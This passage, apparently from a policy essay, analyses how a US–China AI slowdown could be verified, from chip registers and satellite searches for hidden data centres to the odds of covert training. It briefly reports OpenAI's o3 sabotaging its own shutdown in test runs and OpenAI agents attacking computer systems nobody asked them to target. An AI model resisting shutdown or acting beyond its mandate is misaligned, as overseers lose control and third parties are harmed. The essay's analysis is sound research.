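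Goldstein writes that governments could not enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply chain and installing physical monitoring devices. He presents this as an obstacle, but he also writes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing. That concentration would make verification somewhat easier, because monitors would at least know where to start counting chips.

Goldstein does not conclude that governments should give up. He prefers a collective effort against steep odds to letting the technology develop unchecked.

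### The staff letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter about AI systems that do AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the number at over 1,300 and says the signatories asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination. The government could start building that capacity without first proving that a deal would work.

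The institute makes the same case in more detail, recommending that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on the technical means for verification. The institute thus treats the lack of verification as a problem to work on now, as seismologists did before the test ban.

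In September Amodei went further than his company had in June. He wrote that developers must slow down, because AI was now speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By slowing down he meant taking enough time to make each model safe, and he did not want to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
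2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. They would check safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

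Like the resident inspectors at missile plants under the INF Treaty, the evaluators would know a great deal about the place they watched but learn little about secret work elsewhere. This would matter much more between the United States and China than among American companies, which can hardly hide a large project from their own employees, investors and government. Employee-like access would also reveal valuable training methods, so even a government that was complying would have reason to keep the other's evaluators out.

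A slowdown is also harder to verify than a halt, just as a limit on missiles is harder to verify than a ban. If companies may keep training at a limited pace, an inspector who finds a training run still has to work out whether it breaks the limit.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf was less impressed. He questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Outside evaluators answer part of this complaint, but they are less convincing if the companies can choose them.

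The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict and international cooperation, also objects to the plan to begin with democracies. It argues that a system excluding much of the world will struggle to achieve either verification or legitimacy. This is true of the final system, since a coalition has no right to inspect countries outside it. The argument is a weaker reason not to start with a few countries, because the United States and the Soviet Union developed their missile inspections without waiting for other countries.

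### What Anthropic did without verification

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Verification could help with the first but is irrelevant to the other two.

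This is hard to reconcile with the June paper, in which Anthropic said it expected to pause under the right conditions. Perhaps Amodei meant an open-ended stop and Favaro and Clark meant a short one. But a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's offer would want to know which statement was company policy.

Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic also accompanied the sequel with two steps that don't depend on what other companies do. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it is delaying the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

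Amodei accepts a wait of two weeks alone, but he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would bind his American rivals too. The difference gives a rough idea of how much his willingness to slow down depends on his competitors. The law would not bind China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

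Anthropic seems to demand more verification when it would be giving up more. This is sensible, because a short delay loses little even if a rival ignores it. A company that suspended its best work for a year would risk far more and would need better evidence that others had done the same.

Better monitoring would not resolve a tension in Amodei's position on China. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls may be wise, and they preserve the lead that lets him favour a slowdown. But if Salib is right that China will refuse to stay in second place, they also make China less likely to join one.

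### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September 2026. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Its purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

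Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build, so there is no compliance to verify. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, but it depends on each government choosing to report incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Without such rules, a government that did not report an incident would not clearly have violated its commitment.

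ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the summit left their competition over technology unresolved.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump objected to the rules themselves and did not say he would accept them if somebody could verify them.

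The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that the two leaders had agreed on the military use of AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

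The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI is the only one of the year's commitments that restrains either country, and Bessent mentioned no means of verifying it. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A narrower commitment that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, had no verification either.

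Inspectors would find it extremely hard to check the 2026 commitment. A missile launched on a computer's decision looks the same from outside as one launched on an officer's. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to examine command systems that both countries guard more closely than almost anything else. Even then, an officer who approved every one of the computer's recommendations within a second would technically be involved in the decision.

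The two governments nevertheless accepted the commitment, probably because each already wants its own commanders in charge. Nixon supported an unverified ban on germ weapons for a similar reason. The commitment would be harder to maintain if a military found that it fought better without waiting for human approval, since its rival could then gain by secretly dropping that requirement.

### Design requirement or refusal?

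A demand for verification helps in designing an agreement if the person making it says what verification would be enough and is willing to help build it. The demand amounts to a refusal if no monitoring system could meet it, or if the person would reject the agreement anyway.

The difference matters politically because a slowdown is popular, and a politician who says "only if we can verify it" can agree with its supporters without having to do anything. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide meant to show supporters of a slowdown how difficult one would be, cites the poll.

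| Speaker | What the speaker wants | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 letter | A six-month pause by all key actors | "Verifiable", with no method or standard |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A slowdown by every developer near the frontier | Systems showing that others have slowed, with no stated chance of detection |
| Goldstein | A pause that covers all competitors | China's participation and control of the chip supply |
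| Institute for Progress | Joint US–China guidelines | Measures that the two governments prepare together |
| Amodei, on companies | Time to make each model safe | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Trump, on global rules | No constraints on AI | Verification would not change his position |
| Trump and Xi, on military decisions | Human involvement | Each other's word |

Amodei comes closest to treating verification as a design requirement, at least for companies. He named a method, and Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Anthropic opened its own facilities first, unlike the Reagan administration with its "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Admitting inspectors whom the Chinese government also trusted would be a harder test.

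The June offer falls somewhere in between. Anthropic took on some of the work of meeting its own condition, which is more than Schmidt or Gates offered in 2023. But it remained the only judge of whether others had slowed "in a verifiable manner", and it could raise the standard whenever monitoring improved, as some opponents of the test ban did.

Anthropic could reduce that suspicion by publishing a standard in advance. It might promise to slow down once independent experts judged that monitors had, say, an 80 per cent chance of detecting any training run large enough to overtake the leading models, at least a month before the run finished. Experts and rivals could dispute the figures, but everyone would know what the engineers had to achieve, and Anthropic would find it harder to change its mind once they had met the standard.

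## What proposed AI verification could and could not detect

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that developers build a model from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Training the largest models takes many thousands of them.

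A large cluster of chips also needs a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s, standard AI chips from the American company Nvidia, draw about 10 megawatts continuously. Few companies can supply such chips. TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

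A government cannot prove directly that it has no secret AI project. But its stock of chips is finite, so the more of them it can account for, the smaller any secret project must be.

### Declaring a training run

Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was training.

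*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty whose verification would begin with a register of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long international halt to advanced AI development. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. Each country would also report the type, number and location of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

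Inspectors would then check the register, because self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* need no new technology: inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips, check that a random sample of those listed is present, and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

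Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by counting them. To find out, they would repeat some of the computations recorded in the operator's log, using a computing facility that both governments trusted. Even if the results matched, the operator would still have to show that the logged work left too few chip-hours for an undeclared run.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 calculations in 7.3 days. At that rate, a run of 10^24 calculations, the largest their treaty would allow, takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to account for 96 per cent of them to rule out a larger run that month. If the limit were ten times as high, they would have to account for 61 per cent.

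Sensors could help with verification. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to tell from a data centre's power use what its chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training hidden in a workload declared as inference (the use of a finished model). The test caught most long disguised training runs within a day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster, but so far it is only a schematic design.

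If the evidence suggested a violation, Daley would have a jointly run secretariat request access to the site. The two governments would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what would follow. Under MIRI's draft, a council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either government block an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council votes against it.

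### Finding hidden data centres

The register, the cameras and the power meters cover only declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding hidden facilities, but the eight proposals they compared focused much more on monitored ones.

A data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images and missed all four below that size. For each size of site, the table shows what satellites might detect and how long a run would take at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

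| Size of site, in H100s | What is visible if nobody tries to hide it | Time for 10^24 calculations | Time for 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large building and power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant unusually large for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

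Two of the eight proposals would prohibit training runs above 10^27 calculations, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Satellites could help a great deal to enforce this higher limit, because a single site small enough to escape them would need more than three years to exceed it, but they could do little to enforce MIRI's. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit as a precaution, because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model.

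These detection limits are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government would presumably try to hide a prohibited data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could then rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Monitors can also look for missing chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. This is only weakly reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10^27 calculations in less than two weeks. However, hiding that many in one place would be extraordinarily hard.

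Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track, but this method does not find chips already sold. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

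### What a count of chips would miss

Even a complete count of chips would miss improvements in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10,000 chips to train would take about 370, too few for satellites to detect. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The threefold estimate describes a period when people did nearly all AI research, so the pace may now be faster.

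A model can also become more capable after its main training. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer, without another training run. Developers can also train an existing model further. MIRI's draft limits this further training to 10^23 calculations, but acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using models that are already freely available.

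Developers may not need one large site to train a model. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small sites too. Consumer chips would be even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

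People can develop new research ideas without a data centre. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict some research and check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but Harack and colleagues think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including some for finding covert projects. Interviews will reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people who might talk.

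### How much certainty do the proposals ask for?

Mauricio Baker found in his 2023 history of nuclear verification that every strong system had grown out of a weaker one. He applied similar thinking to AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup.

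Layers that fall short of this could still be strong together. If each of the six had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 88 per cent. But devices attached to declared chips reveal little about a secret data centre. If only the three layers that depend on people could expose such a centre, the chance would fall to 66 per cent.

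The most recent proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), comes from a group of Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure.

| Proposal | Assumptions | What is ready | Admitted gaps | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments badly want a deal, but some would spend billions on cheating | Inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Most technical methods need years of work | Make cheating far costlier, for example by making a secret run take over 100 times as long |
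| Harack and colleagues | Training works across many sites, algorithms improve fast, and even secret military uses may need checking | Some simpler agreements; rules on computing in data centres need a few years' work | AI in weapons and other mobile devices | Governments choose, and add checks if they want more certainty |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules cover only the use of thousands of chips for months | The layers that depend on people | Cheats could probably get round the hardware layers until research improves them | Confident verification, with each layer able to verify compliance alone and the others as backup |
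| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China both fear superintelligence enough to stop | Inspectors with constant access to the chips | Secret state projects, new algorithms | Near-certainty |
| Daley | Both countries value warning, and neither expects a small lead to last | Joint tests could begin unofficially | Nobody knows whether monitors can check compliance without learning secrets | Timely warning |
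| Shih and colleagues | The two countries share some safety commitments | Varies by method | Practical arrangements need more research and testing | "Greater confidence" that others comply |

MIRI's draft has the strictest aim. It says that the creation of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", but also that it is hard to predict how well its measures would prevent a secret project. It still supports the treaty, on the grounds that an unrestrained race would be more dangerous. Senator Kyl and other opponents of the test ban also set a standard that no monitoring system could meet, but they used it to argue against having a treaty.

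Harack and colleagues say that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They conclude that if a perfect verification system covered only 80 per cent of a rival's computing hardware, how much a government should worry would depend on the agreement's purpose. The remaining 20 per cent may matter little if the purpose is to warn of very large projects, but it matters a great deal if one secret run could be disastrous.

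### Using inspectors until the technology is ready

The least intrusive technology is also the least mature. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away. Add-on devices might take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install. Until then, they argue, physical access can often substitute for technology.

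Under MIRI's draft, a developer would have to give officials supervised access to all its training code and data before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors could not take away any storage devices, but a good engineer could remember a valuable training method. The draft lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

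Armed forces have another reason to object to a register of AI chip locations, which would also be a list of targets if the chips became an important part of a country's military power.

Harack and colleagues think cryptography could reduce these drawbacks. As a data centre worked, it would publish short codes that commit its operator to a record of the work without revealing the record. The operator would later take the record to a neutral data centre that both governments had inspected. Software there would check that the record matched the codes, test it against the rules and report only the result. Nobody has built such a system on this scale. Both governments would also have to trust the hardware, even though nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

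A government worried about its secrets may want to delay submitting its records for checking. The delay would reduce the risk of a leak, but a violation could then come to light only after the model was finished, too late for the warning Daley wants.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. His argument runs as follows:

1. A government fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts what others may see.
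2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in other countries use the doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification means more access, which increases the fear of spying.

He expects AI to speed up this cycle. Software that can spot a prohibited training run in a stream of routine data can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Before handing over data, a government also has to consider what a rival might learn from it using future systems.

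The United States followed this pattern in the talks on a biological weapons protocol, where it first pressed for milder inspections and then rejected the draft as too weak. The INF Treaty is an exception, because the United States reduced its demands to protect its own secrets and still signed. Fear of spying need not lead a government to demand stricter verification if it wants the agreement enough to accept some doubt.

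One of the two remedies Daley suggests is to limit disclosure, so that monitors learn only whether a country has complied, and the inspected country can check what they collected and kept. He admits that researchers have tested this only on six narrow tasks, and not against a hostile government. Limited disclosure would probably work best at declared data centres, where inspectors know in advance what they need to ask. It would help less at a suspected secret site, because inspectors may have to look around the whole building to find out what it is for.

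His other remedy is for the two countries to test monitoring methods together and state how uncertain the results are. They would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the work, and let a panel trusted by both countries handle the sensitive parts. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

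The test-ban talks suggest this could help. If the Geneva experts had agreed on a range of uncertainty in 1958, the small correction that followed might have damaged confidence in their network less. The joint measurements of 1988 later helped win over people who distrusted the seismology.

Joint testing would not persuade people who oppose the agreement for other reasons, and Daley expects his remedies only to slow the cycle. Joint testing could also take too long. The seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts worked together for two decades, so Daley wants short rounds of tests that researchers can revise as AI changes. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Their joint paper is a start, but letting a rival try such methods on one's own chips is much harder than writing about them together.

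## Would weakly verified AI limits reward cheaters?

Testing monitoring methods together makes sense only if both governments want an agreement that works. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an AI treaty intending to break it. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, published their article.

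### The case for refusing any limit

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would mostly obey a limit on AI because the American legal system enforces treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it.

China also trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them. The United States would therefore lose the most from a treaty that slowed everyone, and China would gain further by secretly speeding up.

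Dodge and Hochberg do not think inspectors could prevent this. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, with no change that an inspector could see. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that contains this claim, working from a conversation with one of the authors.)

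Their case would be much stronger if they argued that a small lead in AI could become permanent. If models speed up AI research, the country with the best models improves them fastest, and the gap widens. Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein wrote in Lawfare in 2025 that the winner of an AI race might gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance", and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war.

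Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue against a race, but a sceptic can use the same premise against a treaty. A country that kept its promise while a rival secretly trained a better model might never recover. It would also have given up its own lead, which was its best protection.

Part of that loss would happen without any cheating. If a treaty froze AI at today's level, Chinese developers could lawfully train models up to that level and catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this makes a deal hard to reach, because Washington would balk at terms that let China catch up and Beijing would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment. Better monitoring would not resolve that conflict.

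Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also weakens their argument about verification. They say that nobody can inspect or cap the chips, models, talent and electricity that AI depends on, but they want the United States and its allies to deny China access to most of these, including chips already sold. Denying China chips also requires keeping track of them, so the evidence they cite of smuggling through Singapore and of Chinese customers renting restricted chips through cloud services is a problem for their policy as well as for verified limits.

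How much a cheater could gain depends on how much compute it can hide, how soon others would find out, how fast the hidden work progresses, how fast others can respond, and what a lead is worth.

### Would anyone find the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million AI chips, roughly 5 per cent of the world's total, to remain untraced. This is only a rough guide to how many chips one country could hide, because the untraced chips probably belong to many different owners, and a company whose purchases are known could also move its chips somewhere secret. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's chips, though it looked only for large sites.

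The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the proposal, the deal would track 98.5 per cent of chips, and the verification technology would take one or two years to develop.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows what outsiders can learn about a large site that nobody is hiding. The two Epoch AI researchers identified the cooling units in satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia and estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to the computers inside. Water vapour and moving fans helped them tell which buildings were in use. Using Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the working chips were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity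 of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

The estimate could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, so satellites can find such a site, but inspectors would still have to count the chips. Satellite images can also help check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found discrepancies between company announcements and the construction visible at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates.

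A government could try to hide a large site in several ways. Koopmanschap and Barten cite official figures for 137 American cryptocurrency mines totalling 10,275 megawatts of capacity. The average mine could therefore power about 75,000 H100s, and its steady power demand would look much like a data centre's. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, within the range of the largest naval reactors, so a secret site might not need the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether sensors could detect computers on the seabed, a question nobody had seriously investigated before.

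A government could also hide its chips across many small sites. Epoch AI acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that obscure data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Intelligence agencies would probably find one enormous secret data centre but might miss the same number of chips in fifty ordinary buildings. The Institute for Progress wants the agencies to develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

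None of the main verification proposals estimates how long monitors would take to find a secret site. American analysts took several years to notice the radar at Krasnoyarsk, which was far more conspicuous than a data centre disguised as a cryptocurrency mine.

### How long would a covert run take?

Suppose a model takes three months to train on a country's full fleet of AI chips. The same run would take 30 months on 10 per cent of the fleet and 25 years on 1 per cent.

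Better training methods shorten these times. Suppose that efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and that the secret team adopts every improvement as it appears. A team using a share s of the fleet then finishes after T years, where

s × (g^T − 1) / ln g = 0.25.

The 0.25 is the quarter of a year that the full fleet would need.

| Hidden share | No progress | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
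|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 21 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 5 years | 33 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| 1.5% | 17 years | 5 years | 32 months | 19 months |
| 1% | 25 years | 6 years | 3 years | 21 months |

Threefold growth matches the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty. The last column imagines that AI has greatly accelerated research.

A team that cannot change its methods during a run takes longer than one that can. If methods become three times as efficient each year, it finishes soonest by waiting for better methods before it starts. A team with 10 per cent of the fleet would wait 11 months and finish after 22 months, and one with 1 per cent would wait three years and finish after almost four.

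The table gives the hidden share as a fraction of the fleet that the cheater has to match. If China had a tenth as much compute as the United States and hid a tenth of it, the secret fleet would be only 1 per cent as large as the American one. China would then need about three years to match a three-month American run, even with threefold annual growth.

China's actual share is uncertain. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, but Chinese companies also use foreign chips. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that they have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, and that this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Chinese government could not easily hide these chips from the foreign companies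 that operate them, so a secret fleet would have to rely mainly on chips inside China.

By the same arithmetic, China has a reason to fear American cheating. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China, hiding a tenth of it would give a secret American project as many chips as China's entire fleet. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that American law and openness make this unlikely, but that might not reassure a Chinese official.

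### Research during a pause

A pause that limits only large training runs leaves honest laboratories free to develop more efficient methods, and a cheating government can use any they publish. In the table, threefold growth in efficiency cuts the time needed with 1 per cent of the fleet from 25 years to three.

The sites that inspectors have to find would also keep shrinking. After a decade of threefold annual growth, a run that once needed 10,000 chips would need only one. Nobody knows whether progress could continue that fast for that long, but even a much slower rate would eventually defeat a pause that relied on counting chips.

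Restricting research would slow this process, but it requires far more surveillance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks its proposed mechanisms partly by their drawbacks, which include the loss of privacy. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest future work to estimate how much research bans could slow the growth in efficiency. A ban might also stop work that would make AI safer, unless officials could reliably tell that work apart from the research they meant to restrict.

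A long halt would therefore need stricter monitoring every year. A short one might end before more efficient methods helped a cheater much.

### What is a lead worth?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that the lead had grown to nine months by late November, up from between three and six.

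It is much less clear whether a lead of that size would be decisive. The critique notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and says that eight months in AI might not let the United States dominate everything. One of the plan's authors replied that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate an eight-month lead would be a fourfold advantage, but nobody knows how much that would help in a war.

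No country has yet had a lead in AI systems that could improve themselves without human help, so the claim that such a lead would be permanent is untested. It's plausible enough to take seriously, but it would be odd to use it as an argument against treaties and not against racing, since it also implies that one country will soon dominate the other if they keep racing.

The United States could join a treaty without losing its whole lead. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI safety rules would slow American companies too little to affect the race with China. This may be true of tests and reporting requirements, but a one-year halt that China ignored could erase an eight-month lead.

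### Replies to the sceptics, and where they fail

Supporters of a treaty can point out that China would also race without one, and would progress faster than if a treaty forced it to work in secret with a tenth of its chips. This is a good reply if the main danger is AI itself, because less work on dangerous systems reduces the risk to everyone.

The reply fails if the main danger is falling behind. Suppose that without a treaty the United States does ten units of AI work a year and China does one. Under a full halt, the United States does none, while China secretly does 0.1. The world's total falls by 99 per cent, but China is the only country still advancing.

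Slower work also gives monitors more time. Suppose that they have a constant chance each month of discovering a secret run:

| Length of the run | 2% chance a month | 10% chance a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 27% |
| 14 months | 25% | 77% |
| 3 years | 52% | 98% |

Whistleblowers could provide some of that chance. If each participant had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a project each year, a three-year project would have a 78 per cent chance of exposure with 500 people, but only 14 per cent with 50. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people for well over a decade before a defector exposed it.

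AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It compares hiding an unapproved run from inspectors inside laboratories and data centres to trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for declared sites, but a secret project would use an undeclared site, where there would be no inspectors.

The parties could also keep their chips and staff ready to resume training as soon as they found a violation. In the earlier example, a cheater with 10 per cent of the fleet and threefold growth in efficiency finishes after 14 months. Suppose that an honest country with a full fleet of its own needs three months to restart. If it has kept up with the new methods, it would then need less than a month of computing to match the cheater, so it could finish first if it discovered the run by about month 10. With its old methods,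 it would have to discover the run by about month 8.

A large American fleet of AI chips would help against a cheater. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, a secret site as powerful as Horinger would need almost five months to perform 10^27 calculations, while Colossus 2 could do the same work in about ten days. But the fleet would not help if monitors discovered the secret run only after it had finished and given the cheater a decisive lead. Keeping everything ready also makes breakout easier, because a country that can resume quickly after a rival cheats can resume just as quickly without provocation.

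Finally, a cheater could lose control of the system it builds. The Center for American Progress argued in September that both countries need time for methods of controlling AI to catch up with its abilities. Dodge and Hochberg also take the danger seriously, citing an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown, it still did so in seven of 100.

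A government that accepted this evidence would have a strong reason not to train a more powerful model in secret, where fewer outsiders could check it. But leaders may trust their own engineers or think that falling behind is worse. An uncontrolled system could harm other countries as much as the one that built it, so a careful government might hold back because of the risk and still be harmed by a reckless government's system.

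### How much missed cheating can an agreement tolerate?

An agreement can tolerate more missed cheating if the honest party gives up little to join it. Suppose that the agreement brings that party a benefit B if it misses no violation and a harm H if it misses one, both compared with having no agreement. The agreement is worth having, on average, if the chance of a missed violation is below

B / (B + H).

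The values below are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Agreement | What the honest party gives up | Benefit | Harm of a missed violation | Highest tolerable chance |
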